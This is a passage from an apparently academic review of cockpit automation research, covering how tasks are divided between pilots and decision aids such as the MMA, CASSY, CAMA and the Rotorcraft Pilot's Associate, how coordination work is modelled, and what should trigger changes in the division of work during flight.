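Many of the MMA crews blamed the sensors, saying that the machine's decisions could be fully valid only if the information behind them was highly reliable. Davies thought their experience with existing radar warning receivers had influenced this view. The test pilots had similar worries. If a machine detected a missile site, they would wonder whether the site was real, whether it had run out of missiles, and whether its radar had been switched on only to deceive them. They were willing to let a computer combine sensor data autonomously if it proved accurate and gave a confidence level with each result, such as 70 per cent for its identification of an aircraft's type.

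Doubtful sensor data would explain why crews trusted the machine more with fuel than with threats, but not why they gave it more authority over chaff than over the route. A false missile warning could lead the machine to release chaff or to change the route.

This difference fits better with how open each decision is. Once a missile has acquired the aircraft, the crew has few defensive choices. A route can depend on cloud in a valley, the position of other aircraft or how comfortable the pilot is at low level, and nobody can be sure that the list is complete. The pilots who tested CASSY, the German cockpit assistant, liked its automatic re-planning, but an air traffic controller had already decided what the aircraft should do. However, only two of the MMA crews complained about missing factors, which counts against this explanation.

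The consequences of an error also matter, though they cannot fully explain the crews' choices. A needless release of chaff wastes some of a limited stock, whereas a bad route could take the aircraft over a second missile battery. A wrong fuel prediction can also lose the aircraft, yet the crews let the machine monitor fuel silently. They may have expected to catch a fuel error in time, since fuel usually runs down gradually and the pilot can check the gauge.

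Automatic chaff probably appealed to aircrew partly because a pilot under attack may have no time to answer a question. Aircraft systems already managed fuel to a large extent, so familiarity may have made aircrew more willing to leave that task to the aid.

The trial cannot separate these explanations because the tasks differed in all these ways at once. A better test would change one thing at a time. For example, the engineers could have shown crews the same proposed route twice, once with confirmed threat positions and once with positions from a warning receiver. If the crews had still wanted the machine to wait in the first case, poor data could not have been the main reason.

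### Drawing the route by hand

All the crews thought the displays gave them enough information to assess the threat and choose a new route. They would have preferred to change the route manually and have the MMA continually assess the result for time, fuel and danger.

The crews wanted to devise the route themselves and have the machine find the problems. None of the three levels of authority describes this arrangement. At level 3, the machine devises a route and the pilot decides whether to use it. The demonstration software could already do part of what the crews wanted, as users could add, move or delete waypoints and the MMA would advise whether the route was still feasible.

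Suppose the pilot moves a waypoint behind a ridge to avoid a missile battery. The MMA calculates that the new leg adds 20 seconds and 40 kg of fuel, and leaves the aircraft exposed for 8 seconds instead of 30. If he knows the valley is full of cloud, he has already taken that into account, even though the computer has no weather report. He also doesn't have to compare the machine's plan with one he has been forming in his head, a task Statler criticised.

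A French study suggests another reason for the preference. In a paper on the Copilote Electronique in the 1990 Wright Laboratory proceedings, René Amalberti and Gilles Champigneux described four years of research on pilots flying fast, low missions. The pilots spent 50 to 65 minutes preparing a mission and 45 to 60 minutes flying it. They fitted the route to their own abilities. Experts could navigate by smaller landmarks, while novices looked for large ones and ended up with longer routes. Two pilots with the same orders could therefore produce quite different plans, both acceptable. A computer that found the route least exposed to missiles might give a novice one he could not follow.

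Pilots at the 1994 workshop made a similar point about decision aids in general. According to the executive summary in the Wright Laboratory volume, they wanted information relevant to their own criteria and did not want to become "tag along button pushers".

Some recent evidence suggests that this kind of support works. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) reports a study of 32 professional pilots in a realistic setting. It compared a system that recommended decisions with one that supported the pilots' reasoning throughout. Recommendations push pilots to reason backwards from the proposed answer. Continuous support helped them reason forwards and think more about what lay beyond the system's limits, and they decided faster when they also had recommendations. But the forward support could be disrupted, so giving pilots both kinds of help does not guarantee that they will keep thinking for themselves.

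Manual re-routing also has a drawback that the MMA crews did not face, because they were not under fire. A pilot flying at low level may have no time to move waypoints and may never think of the best route. The MMA could keep a proposal ready in case he asks for one, but somebody would have to decide when it should offer one unprompted.

### Too many messages

The MMA sent its warnings, advice and reports of completed tasks to a panel on the first screen. Davies accepted that the panel was contrived and would not suit a real cockpit, where she thought speech would work better. It still showed the danger of overloading the pilot with interruptions. She described a person as "essentially a single channel processor" and concluded that the team needed to do more to rank the messages and protect the pilot from them at crucial moments.

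This finding does not fit well with the crews' own answers. They put most tasks other than monitoring and re-routing at level 2, and every level 2 task produces a report. Suppose five such tasks finish in the last minute before the target and each report takes four seconds to read. The pilot would spend 20 seconds reading, a third of the time he has left. He could miss this total when answering a questionnaire that covers the tasks one by one, because each report seems reasonable on its own.

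The test pilots worried that their own wish to know what the machine was doing, or to approve its actions, might increase their workload. The scale that Hicks and Ross used offers a partial remedy, because it distinguishes a machine that notifies the pilot immediately from one that waits for a convenient moment. The MMA's level 2 covers both. The machine could wait until after the attack to report that the identification equipment is on standby, but it would have to report a missile launch immediately.

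Better wording would also reduce the burden. The test pilots wanted to know the consequence of a fault, such as how far the aircraft could still roll, more than which flap had jammed. Similarly, all the MMA crews found it most useful to have threats labelled as radar-guided or infrared-guided, rather than by exact type or range. They also valued the red sections of the route line, which showed where the route was dangerous, but found the risk display ambiguous and had to interpret it themselves.

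Nobody measured how many messages the crews missed or how long they took to respond. The crews had no aircraft to fly, so the demonstration may well have understated the problem.

### What the trial could not test

Nine people are too few to give reliable proportions. If they had been a random sample of aircrew, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the proportion of all aircrew who wanted re-routing to wait, based on eight of the nine, would run from 52 to nearly 100 per cent. For doubts about defensive options, which three people had, it would run from 7 to 70 per cent. The difference between three people with doubts about defensive options and two with doubts about weapon arming is not meaningful.

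Davies also acknowledged that the MMA was still at an early stage and that the team could not measure performance in a realistic and uncertain mission. The team therefore learned which division of work the crews liked, but not whether it would help more aircraft reach the target and return home.

The partners had planned to test the division between pilot and machine in a real-time simulation in the project's last phase. Catford wrote in the 1990 Wright Laboratory volume that refining the division was a primary purpose of the simulation. The test pilots thought that repeated experience of a machine being right more often than they were would build trust more than explanations of its reasoning. A simulation would also have provided that experience, which one demonstration could not.

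The US Army got further with its Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, a helicopter aid that chose what to show on the cockpit displays according to what the crew seemed to be doing. *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* (Miller and Hannen, 1999) describes tests with eight pilots, in four crews, who trained for about 11 hours in a simulator and 14 in a classroom. Each crew then flew 14 short scenarios and four full missions of 60 to 90 minutes, half of them with the associate and half with the same advanced equipment without it.

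The pilots' average workload score fell from 57 points without the associate to 46 with it, a statistically significant difference, while their ratings of their own performance did not change significantly. They reported having to correct the display changes somewhere between "seldom" and "now and then". They could switch off any of these functions, but all eight left them all on during the full missions. This is better evidence of acceptance than the MMA questionnaire because the pilots had experienced the associate's mistakes. But it is still evidence about opinions, because Miller and Hannen had not finished analysing the performance data. The simulation also excluded the associate's ability to allocate tasks between the crew and the computer.

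Even a test like this would not have shown whether task modelling divides work better than the standard method. The Fitts list would have led designers to roughly the same broad division that Davies reported. Task modelling did let the team ask about chaff separately from the rest of electronic warfare, and the answers differed. A test of whether that detail improves a cockpit would need two design teams to divide the work on the same aircraft, each using a different method. Crews who did not know which method had produced which cockpit would then fly both, while the researchers recorded arrival times, fuel remaining, exposure to missiles and missed messages.

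## Finding the extra work that a division of tasks creates

The aircrew in the MMA trial approved the aid's tasks one at a time, but the reports from those tasks could together have overloaded a pilot. Reading them is coordination work, which is the informing, checking, waiting and handing over that arises when designers divide a job. A list of a pilot's existing tasks will not include this work, because a pilot who does the whole job alone has nobody to coordinate with. Designers can find much of it on paper by examining what has to pass from one task to the next.

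### Counting the handovers

Suppose a missile battery appears near the planned route. Somebody has to assess the danger, choose a new leg, calculate the speed and fuel it needs, and decide whether the fuel margin is acceptable. A designer who considers these tasks separately might give the assessment and the calculation to the computer, and leave the choice of leg and the decision about fuel to the pilot. The work would then pass between the computer and the pilot three times.

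Each crossing between the pilot and the computer takes time. Say the pilot needs 3 seconds to read a result from the computer and 4 seconds to check what it is based on, such as how old the battery's reported position is. He then takes 4 seconds to enter the new leg and 2 seconds to confirm that the computer has the right one, and waits another 2 seconds for the speed and fuel figures.

The alternative is to divide the chain into two blocks. The pilot assesses the danger and chooses the leg. The computer does the rest and interrupts him only if the fuel margin is below the minimum he set before take-off.

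| | Alternating | In blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the danger | Computer | Pilot, 10 seconds |
| Choose a new leg | Pilot, 15 seconds | Pilot, 15 seconds |
| Calculate speed and fuel | Computer | Computer |
| Decide whether the margin is acceptable | Pilot, 5 seconds | Computer |
| Handovers | 3 | 1 |
| Pilot's time on the tasks | 20 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Pilot's time on handovers | 22 seconds | 6 seconds |
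| Pilot's total time | 42 seconds | 31 seconds |

The alternating division gives the pilot less work on the tasks themselves but keeps him busy 11 seconds longer. He could save 10 seconds by skipping the checks. The computer also has to wait for the pilot. At 480 knots, the aircraft covers 2 miles in the 15 seconds he spends choosing a leg, so the assessment he started from is slightly out of date by the time he finishes.

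The blocks also have drawbacks. The pilot may assess the battery less accurately than the computer would, and the preset margin has the same weakness as a PACT contract made on the ground. Counting handovers reveals extra work that comparing abilities would miss, but it does not settle which division is better.

### Five requirements for an allocation

Amy Pritchett, So-Young Kim and Karen Feigh at the Georgia Institute of Technology worked on a more thorough way to find this extra work. They distinguish *taskwork*, which the mission needs no matter who does it, from *teamwork*, the coordination work that exists only because several people or machines share the job.

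*Requirements for effective function allocation* (2014), the first of three companion papers, sets out five requirements. Each person or machine must be able to perform each function it receives, and all of them together. The teamwork must be reasonable. The division must suit how the work unfolds over time, and designers should choose it deliberately, before they settle the technology and displays.

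Comparing people with machines function by function addresses only the first requirement. An airline crew can reprogram the flight computer and can find the charts for a new route. But when a controller suddenly changes the route, the crew has to do both at once while still flying the aircraft and answering the radio.

The timing requirement covers tasks that interfere with each other. Suppose the pilot flies with the control column while an automatic throttle manages the engines. Whenever the throttle changes the speed, the nose tends to rise or fall and the pilot has to correct it. The pilot is then reacting to the throttle every few seconds, although "manage speed" and "control pitch" looked like separate functions on the list.

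### Running a model of the work

The second paper, *Modeling human-automation function allocation* (2014), presents Work Models that Compute, a way of simulating the work under different allocations. Eric Johnson describes the simulation in detail in *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, the final report to NASA on a project that involved all three researchers.

The model consists of actions and resources. A resource is a fact about the aircraft or its surroundings, such as the airspeed. An action reads some resources and changes others, much as an MMA task turned information into an output. Each action also has a duration and a time when it is next due, which the MMA's task models did not include.

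A pilot who controls the speed by hand needs one action, which changes one resource. If the automation controls the speed, the pilot needs a different action, setting the target speed, and the model gains that target as a second resource. An aircraft can fly without a target speed, so the new action and the new resource come entirely from the division of work.

The simulation program performs whichever action is due soonest, works out when it will next be due and puts it back in the queue. The simulated pilot can handle only a limited number of actions at once. If another arrives when he is at that limit, he delays or interrupts the least important one and returns to it later. To test a different allocation, the researchers reassign the taskwork and add the teamwork that the new allocation requires.

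The third paper, *Measuring human-automation function allocation* (2014), defines eight measures for comparing the results. Workload covers all the pilot's actions, including teamwork. Incoherence means that the pilot or the machine has scattered parts of functions instead of whole ones. A mismatch between responsibility and authority arises when the machine carries out a function but the pilot remains responsible for it. Authority here means the job of carrying out the function, whereas the MMA's levels of authority described how freely the machine could act. The fourth measure counts how often the automation interrupts the pilot.

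The other four depend more on circumstances. They cover how long the automation operates outside the conditions it can handle, how many of the pilot's actions he could not have predicted, whether the division still suits him when pressure changes how he works, and whether the flight achieves its goals.

### Four ways to fly into Los Angeles

The researchers tried the measures on a simulated Boeing 747-400 descending from 31,000 feet towards Los Angeles. They compared four allocations:

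- Highly automated: controllers send instructions directly to the flight computer, which flies the route while the pilot confirms and monitors. No airliner worked this way at the time.
- Mostly automated: the pilot receives the instructions and programs the flight computer, which then flies the route.
- Mixed: the computer steers the aircraft along the route, but the pilot sets the targets for height and speed.
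- Mostly manual: the pilot sets the targets for heading, height and speed, and the autopilot follows them.

Some flights went to plan. In others, the controller cleared the aircraft to descend too late or sent it to an unexpected waypoint, or a tailwind pushed it off its profile. The simulated pilot either reacted to the most obvious needs, followed a routine, or looked ahead, and could handle 3, 7 or 50 actions at a time (50 was in effect no limit). With three versions of each abnormal situation, this made 360 flights.

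| Allocation | Pilot's actions per flight, no limit | Functions given wholly to one side | Mismatches | Interrupted checklists or briefings per flight | Seconds off the planned descent after a late clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly automated | 543 | 14 of 21 | 3 | 0.18 | 621 |
| Mostly automated | 544 | 15 of 21 | 2 | 0.22 | 650 |
| Mixed | 902 | 14 of 21 | 1 | 0.99 | 435 |
| Mostly manual | 773 | 16 of 21 | 0 | 1.03 | 435 |

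The mixed allocation required the most actions, 66 per cent more than the highly automated one, although a designer might expect its workload to fall in the middle. The pilot had to keep setting targets, as in the manual allocation, and also monitor the computer's steering, as in the automated ones. Sharing a function can therefore leave the pilot with both kinds of work.

Johnson also concludes that automation changed the kind of work without reducing the total, because the highly automated and mostly manual allocations did not differ significantly. This argument is weak because the manual pilot performed 42 per cent more actions, and much of the variation that made the difference insignificant came from conditions the researchers had chosen, such as how far ahead the pilot looked. The stronger finding is that monitoring made up most of the work in the automated allocations.

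In the highly automated allocation, the machine managed the waypoints, the vertical profile and communication with controllers, but the pilot was answerable for all three, which makes three mismatches. The researchers left out heading, airspeed and vertical speed, assuming that a certified autopilot could be responsible for them. But a machine cannot answer for an accident, and Johnson acknowledges elsewhere that automation has no sense of responsibility. If those three functions also count, the mismatches across the four allocations rise from 3, 2, 1 and 0 to 6, 5, 4 and 3. The order stays the same, but even in the mostly manual allocation the pilot has to answer for work that the machine does.

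Mismatches create extra monitoring, which had a low priority in the simulation. The simulated pilot dropped these checks when he reached his limit or reacted only to obvious needs. If real pilots do the same, an allocation that relies on them to catch the machine's errors is least safe when they are busiest.

The figures for whole functions are less informative because they depend on how the researchers drew their diagram of the work. They do show that sending the controllers' instructions directly to the computer left part of the job with the pilot. He no longer talked with the controllers, but he still had to confirm the messages and change radio frequencies.

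No allocation was best on every measure. The manual one had the fewest mismatches but the most interruptions, mainly because the aircraft strayed from its planned speed more often, which set off a warning. After a late clearance, the manual and mixed allocations returned to the planned descent sooner because the pilot could command a steep descent directly. In the tailwind, the automated allocations did better because the computer corrected the flight path continuously, whereas a pilot following a routine checked it once a minute. Pritchett and Feigh (2013), in *Human-Centered Automation*, reached the same general conclusion, that no single design can maximise everything people want from automation.

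The case study was meant to validate the measures, and Johnson counts them as valid if they detect the known problems of dividing work. But the researchers had built several of those problems into the model. For example, they listed the monitoring that each allocation would require and assumed that the pilot would not notice the computer's limit on the rate of descent. The simulation could show how such problems add up over a flight of nearly half an hour, but not that real pilots would have them.

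### Drawing the work in lanes

A designer without a simulation can use an operational event sequence diagram, a type of chart dating from 1961. Each person or machine has its own lane, and time runs along the lanes. Symbols mark operations, decisions, checks, delays, and the sending and receiving of information. Arrows connect the symbols in order.

The chart makes coordination work easy to see, because every handover is an arrow from one lane to another. In the missile battery example, the alternating division would have three of these arrows, plus symbols for the pilot's checks and his 2-second wait. The MMA's chain of tasks showed what information each step needed, but it had no lanes, so the same chain could describe a division with one handover or three.

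In *Spot the difference*, Harris, Stanton and Starr (2015) used these diagrams to plan a single-pilot passenger aircraft. They chose take-off because the two pilots normally have a lot to do and to tell each other then. The diagrams showed which of the second pilot's tasks would suit automation and which would no longer be necessary.

Raising the landing gear illustrates the difference between work the flight requires and work that only coordinates the crew. In a typical two-pilot take-off, the second pilot announces that the aircraft is climbing. The flying pilot asks for the gear to come up, and the second pilot repeats the request, moves the lever and reports that the wheels are up. With one pilot, somebody or something must still detect the climb and raise the gear, and automation could do both. The request and its repetition are no longer needed because they only coordinated the two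 pilots. The pilot still needs to know where the wheels are, so something must replace the final report, perhaps a light.

A conversation between pilots can catch errors as well as pass on a request. If the flying pilot asks to raise the gear too early, the second pilot can object that the aircraft is not climbing yet. Removing the exchange also removes this check, so a designer should identify the errors each redundant task used to catch and provide another way to catch them.

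Harris and colleagues go too far in saying that other formal methods of allocation cannot identify tasks that become redundant. The Georgia Tech model does something similar. When its researchers gave the controllers' instructions back to the pilot, they removed the task of confirming the computer's messages, since it no longer had a purpose. The diagrams are much simpler to make, however, and a pilot can look at one and point out a missing step.

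### The second pilot's checks

Huddlestone, Sears and Harris (2017), in *The use of operational event sequence diagrams and work domain analysis techniques*, applied the method to taxiing to the gate in poor visibility. They first used manuals, standard procedures, and interviews with test pilots and senior airline captains to diagram how two pilots do the work now. They then listed the problems a single pilot would face and redrew the diagram to include new technology and reassigned tasks.

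They also drew a hierarchy from the purpose of taxiing down to the equipment, which helped them ask why each task existed as well as who performed it.

Much of the second pilot's work turned out to be checking, surveillance and monitoring. Automated systems could do some of it, and a pilot on the ground could do the rest by data link. This ground pilot would support several aircraft, because an airline that employed one for each aircraft would save little. NASA first considered having each person on the ground support up to 20 aircraft in normal operations, and later up to 12.

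These ratios create coordination work of their own. Suppose each of 12 aircraft needs the ground pilot for 3 minutes in every hour. The total is only 36 minutes, but if the requests come at random, two or more aircraft will need help at the same moment for about 7 minutes of the hour. A single aircraft's diagram would not show this overlap, since the ground pilot's lane would be almost empty. Bad weather increases the overlap by giving many crews the same problem at once.

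Supporters of single-pilot aircraft point out that a second pilot creates coordination work too. Stanton, Harris and Starr (2015), in *The Future Flight Deck*, argue that doubling the crew does not halve the workload, because the captain has to manage and communicate with the other pilot. They report that poor crew teamwork contributed to nearly 23 per cent of fatal accidents in commercial jets. They also cite observations of routine flights in which one or both pilots missed more than half of all errors.

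These figures leave out the accidents that a second pilot prevented, and Stanton and colleagues concede that nobody can know how many there were. When one pilot misses an error and the other catches it, having two pilots has worked. The figures show that a second pilot is an imperfect check, but an aircraft could still be less safe without one.

The same paper compares four single-pilot arrangements with the present two-pilot cockpit. The researchers mapped which people and systems would have to interact in each, then analysed the maps as networks. An arrangement that split the crew between the aircraft and the ground appeared at least as resilient as two pilots in the cockpit. But a network analysis judges resilience by the connections, and a ground pilot with a good data link to one aircraft may still be watching another when the first takes a wrong turn.

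When Harris wrote *Single Pilot Airline Operations* (2023), the industry expected single-pilot cargo flights in the early 2030s and passenger flights later that decade. Harris thinks engineers may solve the technical and safety problems, and that the harder question may be whether airlines can operate the aircraft. For example, every pilot would have to be a captain, but many pilots now gain experience in the second seat, often on small regional airliners. An analysis of take-off or taxiing would not list this training among the second pilot's tasks.

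### What has to wait for crews

Before anyone builds a cockpit, designers can use these methods to count handovers, find unassigned tasks, and identify functions that a pilot is responsible for but does not perform. This is useful because a diagram is easy to change.

The time estimates are much less certain. The 4 seconds allowed for checking the battery's position could be 2 or 10 in a real cockpit, and the pilot might not check at all. The Georgia Tech researchers avoided part of this problem by counting actions, but they had no data on how demanding each action was, so a glance at the altitude counted the same as reprogramming a route. In *Incorporating Automation*, Goodman, Miller and Rusnock (2015) modelled workload on a smaller scale, for a player of a tablet game in which automation could take over tasks. Testing such predictions costs much less in a game than in a cockpit.

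People also do things that a modeller would not think to include. The simulated pilot always resumed an interrupted checklist, while real pilots sometimes skip a step or abandon the rest. It also worked in the same style throughout the flight, whereas a real pilot might start by planning ahead and end by reacting to whichever warning was loudest. Unexpected events are especially hard to simulate because the researchers must write the pilot's response beforehand.

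Johnson therefore recommends comparing the simulation with trials that use real pilots. Researchers can apply most of the same measures in a simulator or on real flights. If the model predicts that the pilot will check the computer's route 20 times during an arrival but crews check it only 6 times, the designers know they cannot rely on the other 14 checks. They can then improve the display or give the pilot less to monitor.

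*Demonstration of the 'Work Models that Compute' Simulation Framework* (IJtsma, Ma and colleagues, 2018) reports that researchers have since used the framework to study air traffic management and spacecraft operations. The approach can therefore describe other kinds of work.

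## Changing the division of work during flight

Designers who divide the work in advance have to guess how busy the pilot will be at each moment. An aid with the task models on board can instead follow the flight, work out what the crew is doing, and take on more or less of the work as conditions change.

A task model needs little change for this. For example, if the pilot had kept the task of switching the identification equipment to standby, the MMA could have used the same model to check that he did it. It would have detected the aircraft crossing the line, checked the equipment's setting, and reminded him if he had not changed it within, say, ten seconds. The German cockpit assistant CASSY made such checks throughout a flight.

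### How CASSY told errors from intentions

In their paper in the 1994 Wright Laboratory proceedings, Gerlach and Onken set two requirements for an assistant like CASSY. It must guide the crew's attention to the most urgent task. If the crew still has too much to do, it must use technical means to turn the situation into one they can handle normally. A pilot who has forgotten to lower the flaps should therefore get a reminder before a machine lowers them.

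CASSY began by calculating a complete flight plan from the goal of the flight, the state of the aircraft, the weather and the controllers' instructions. The pilots could accept or modify this plan. A module called the Piloting Expert then used the plan and the aircraft's progress along it to work out what the crew should do next. Its model of correct flying came from pilots' handbooks and air traffic regulations, and covered altitude, speed, course, heading and the aircraft's systems. The model included tolerances for the values, and an adaptive component adjusted these to the individual pilot's habits.

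Another module compared the expected actions with what the crew did. Suppose the plan requires a heading of 090 degrees, give or take 10, and the pilot turns to 070. The turn is outside the tolerance, so the module checks it against stored patterns of behaviour for possible intentions, such as breaking off an approach or leaving the route to avoid a thunderstorm. If there is a storm ahead and the turn fits the pattern for avoiding it, CASSY treats the turn as intentional and calculates a new plan. If no pattern fits, it treats the turn as an error and warns the pilot.

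A pilot who changed his mind therefore didn't have to explain the change to the computer. He didn't have to type in the controllers' instructions either. Aircraft had no data link to the controllers at the time, so a speech recogniser picked up each instruction when the pilot repeated it over the radio, as pilots do anyway.

Sorting deviations in this way is harder if most of them are deliberate. Suppose pilots leave the plan 100 times, 90 on purpose and 10 by mistake, and the software classifies 90 per cent of each kind correctly. It will warn about 9 of the mistakes and 9 of the intended changes, so half of its warnings will be wrong. It will also classify the remaining mistake as intentional and plan the rest of the flight around it.

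Adjusting to the individual pilot should reduce the false warnings, but a computer that adapts to a person can also learn his bad habits, as S.J. Selcon and R.M. Taylor of the RAF's Institute of Aviation Medicine pointed out in the 1990 Wright Laboratory proceedings. If a pilot regularly starts his descent late, the software may begin to treat a late descent as normal for him. Selcon and Taylor thought such systems should adapt to the goals of the task and not just to behaviour. The latest safe point for the descent would then stay fixed, whatever the pilot usually did.

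### Flight tests of CASSY and its military successor

For CASSY's flight tests in June 1994, the pilots sat in an experimental cockpit in the cabin of a research aircraft and flew from Braunschweig to Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hannover. At each airport they broke off the approach and flew back. The developers were testing whether CASSY could cope with the dense traffic around major German airports, which their simulator could not reproduce. Gerlach and Onken report that CASSY processed every instruction the controllers gave.

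The pilots made some errors on purpose and others by accident. CASSY detected them and issued the appropriate warnings. Its wrong warnings were infrequent, and none was critical. But Gerlach and Onken gave no counts, and eleven hours of flying is too little to establish how often CASSY would miss an error. Even if the pilots had made 30 errors and CASSY had caught them all, the true miss rate could have been almost 10 per cent.

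The same university then worked with German industry on CAMA, the Crew Assistant Military Aircraft, for transport crews who fly part of a mission under air traffic control and part at low level over hostile territory. *Pilot's assistant in tactical transport missions* (Lenz and Onken, 2000) reports that CAMA, like CASSY, sorted deviations into errors and intentions. It also used the threats, the terrain and the aircraft's performance to calculate the route with the best chance of survival within a few seconds. The pilot could accept, modify or reject it.

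Low-level flight is a harder test of the method. A published procedure or an instruction determines most of what the pilot should do under air traffic control, but near a missile site there may be several good ways to turn, and no handbook lists them all.

Ten German Air Force transport pilots tried CAMA in a simulator in November 1997 and May 1998. After little training, each flew the same kind of mission three times. They took off, flew through controlled airspace to an entry corridor, continued at low level past missile sites to a drop zone, and returned. On the way, the researchers moved the missile sites, changed the exit corridor and redirected the aircraft to a new destination.

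Afterwards the pilots rated CAMA on scales from 1 (best) to 7. They said that it increased flight safety, mission efficiency and the probability of survival. They were also asked whether they understood CAMA's actions. Pilots can judge that fairly well, but they can judge CAMA's effect on survival much less reliably because they don't know what would have happened on the same mission without it.

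Air force transport pilots then flew with CAMA in March 2000, in controlled and low-level flight. They used the research aircraft ATTAS. *The Cognitive Cockpit Assistant Systems CASSY/CAMA* (Onken, 1999) notes that CASSY had also flown on this aircraft. Lenz and Onken call the CAMA tests successful. The team recorded the sensor inputs and CAMA's internal states to replay the flights in the simulator. Recordings like these would let researchers count missed errors and false warnings.

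### Following goals instead of a script

CASSY and CAMA recognised what the crew was doing so that they could warn and re-plan. The American programmes were also meant to use this knowledge to reassign tasks. The US Air Force set up the Pilot's Associate in 1985 for a single-seat fighter and completed it in 1992. John Zenyuh and colleagues, who worked on it, wrote in the 1994 Wright Laboratory proceedings that the aim was to explore what artificial intelligence could do with the authority to rearrange the displays, watch for pilot error, propose plans and carry out almost any procedure on the pilot's behalf.

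The Army's Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, a five-year, 80-million-dollar programme, adapted the idea to a helicopter with two pilots. Miller and Riley, who worked on its design, explained in the same proceedings that the change of aircraft mattered because a helicopter can slow down, stop and hover. Its crew can therefore do things in many different orders, and a script followed by software will soon stop matching what they do. Goals are easier to track than plans. For example, it may be obvious that a crew wants to hide from a radar long before anyone can tell which of three hills they will hide behind.

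Miller and Hannen describe how the helicopter's associate kept track of the mission's tasks. Before take-off, the planners wrote a network of these tasks, with conditions that showed when each one had started and when it was complete. In flight, the software checked these conditions against the pilots' actions and the state of the aircraft and battlefield. If the actions stopped fitting the current tasks, a component called the Crew Intent Estimator looked for another task or goal that would explain them and changed the network to match.

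In one example, the crew comes under small-arms fire while flying towards the area it has to scout. No sensor on the helicopter can detect this, but the pilot manoeuvres to evade, swings the weapons round and talks on the radio. The software infers from this pattern that the crew is responding to an unexpected enemy. It can then remove the navigation symbols from the map, zoom in on the danger, and reconsider who should do what.

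The tests with eight pilots in early 1998 included intent estimation for this situation only. On a five-point scale of frequency, the pilots gave the software 4.15 for recognising the situation when it should have, slightly above "frequently". They gave it 2.40 for wrongly recognising it when they meant to carry on past the enemy, between "seldom" and "now and then". The developers planned to improve the software's behaviour in deliberate attacks, when crews also manoeuvre and aim weapons but nothing has surprised them.

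The associate reduced several parts of the pilots' workload. Their ratings fell from 62 to 46 for time pressure and from 63 to 49 for effort. They also rated themselves just over half a point more effective with the associate, on a five-point scale. *Subjective Measurement Assessment in a Full Mission Scout-Attack Helicopter Simulation* (Heers and Casper, 1998) describes a separate simulation, with four crews, that tested the effect of the helicopter's advanced sensors and other equipment.

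The developers ran out of time and money before they could include the part of the associate that reassigned tasks, so the benefits in its tests came from other help, such as better plans and displays.

### What should trigger a change

Dynamic allocation means reassigning tasks between the person and the machine during operation. In the 1990 Wright Laboratory proceedings, Yadrick, Judge and Riley used the term for a system that determines when to automate more or fewer tasks, without the pilot's explicit authorisation. They argued that a person may be better than a computer at a task in calm conditions but worse under stress, so a division that suits one part of a mission may be wrong for another. They wanted the system to act like an ideal navigator, who sees that something needs doing, does it and briefly tells the pilot.

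*Workload* is the most obvious trigger. Yadrick and his colleagues were working on a way for a computer to continuously estimate the demands on the pilot. The helicopter's associate calculated a similar estimate from the tasks in progress and how it had assigned them. Such an estimate doesn't account for the pilot's condition, so a tired pilot struggling with two simple tasks will appear to have time to spare.

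A workload trigger can also make tasks pass back and forth between the pilot and the computer. Suppose the computer takes over the radio whenever the pilot's tasks fill more than 90 per cent of his time, and returns it when they fill less. When the load reaches 95 per cent, the computer takes the radio, which accounts for 15 points, and the load falls to 80. The pilot is now below the limit, so he gets the radio back and returns to 95 per cent. The designer can prevent this by having the computer return the radio only when the load has fallen to 70 per cent, which would put the pilot at 85. But the computer will then sometimes keep a task that the pilot has time to do.

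*Events* are easier for a pilot to anticipate, because he can usually see them too. Yadrick, Judge and Riley point out that the F-15 fighter already reassigned small jobs in this way. If a missile under the right wing had locked on to a target and the target moved round to the left, the aircraft transferred the lock to a missile on that side. Pilots liked this because they would have done the same by hand. But an event does not show whether the pilot needs help. A radar warning may come when he has nothing else to do or when he is in the middle of an attack, and a rule based only on the warning will treat both cases alike.

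*Pilot command* leaves no doubt about who made the change, but it relies on the pilot to ask for help when he needs it. Miller and Riley report four experiments that suggest he may not. Students and airline pilots played a computer game with two simultaneous tasks, one of which they could hand to the computer whenever they liked. Their workload had no effect on how much they used the automation, but task complexity and the automation's reliability had large effects.

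The airline pilots were strongly biased towards the automation, and over a third of them kept using it throughout the periods when it was failing, whereas the students soon switched it off. A game with two tasks is far simpler than a combat mission, but the result is evidence against the assumption that a busy pilot will hand over work and take it back at the right times.

Giving commands also takes effort. In a simulator study that J.L. Olson and R. Lynch reported in the 1994 Wright Laboratory proceedings, people played the part of the electronic crew member. A typical ten-minute mission involved 600 exchanges with the pilot, or one a second, and 500 of them were by voice. Zenyuh and his colleagues noted that tactical aircrew communicate perhaps once every 10 to 15 seconds, or 40 to 60 times in ten minutes. The two studies may have counted exchanges differently, but the gap is large enough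 to suggest why designers want a machine that can act without a conversation.

Selcon and Taylor gave a pilot losing consciousness as an example of when the computer should take control. But one of the principles in the paper by Zenyuh and colleagues was that an aid should never seize control. A designer who accepts both has to explain why taking over from an unconscious pilot is not seizing control, and what the computer should do if the pilot is conscious but confused.

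### The cost of handing a task back

With all of these triggers, the pilot eventually gets tasks back and may perform them worse than if he had never given them up. In the 1990 Wright Laboratory proceedings, John Deaton of the US Naval Air Development Center described a plan to measure this "automation deficit" as part of a four-year programme.

In every run of the experiment, participants would do three tasks at once: handle communications, keep their aircraft on a target, and identify friendly and hostile aircraft on a tactical display. Each run would have three segments. In the middle one, the researchers would make one of the tasks harder, and in some runs they would also automate it. In the last segment, participants would do everything by hand again, under the same conditions as in the first.

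If somebody took 2 seconds to identify an aircraft in the first segment and 2.6 in the last, the deficit would be 0.6 seconds. Some of this might be fatigue, which could be measured from the runs without automation. Deaton expected automation to help more with thinking tasks than with tasks of perception and movement, but also to leave a larger deficit afterwards. If he was right, pilots will have the most trouble taking back the tasks they most want to give away when they are busy.

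When Deaton wrote, his team had run only a preliminary experiment to choose suitable levels of workload.

### Knowing who is doing what

The eight British Aerospace test pilots interviewed by Hicks and Ross generally did not want the division of work to change in flight. They wanted to know exactly how every system would behave throughout a mission. They liked being able to tailor an aid to the individual pilot, but doubted they would change the settings between missions, because they would then have another set of variables to remember. They also wanted the cockpit to show unambiguously who was in control of what. A few thought adjustable levels of autonomy could help inexperienced pilots.

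If ten tasks can each belong to either the pilot or the computer, there are 1,024 possible divisions. A pilot who wrongly thinks the computer has a task may leave it undone. Zenyuh and his colleagues also cite an experiment in which people's trust in an automated system and their performance with it both rose slowly while the system was reliable and dropped sharply after it did something abnormal.

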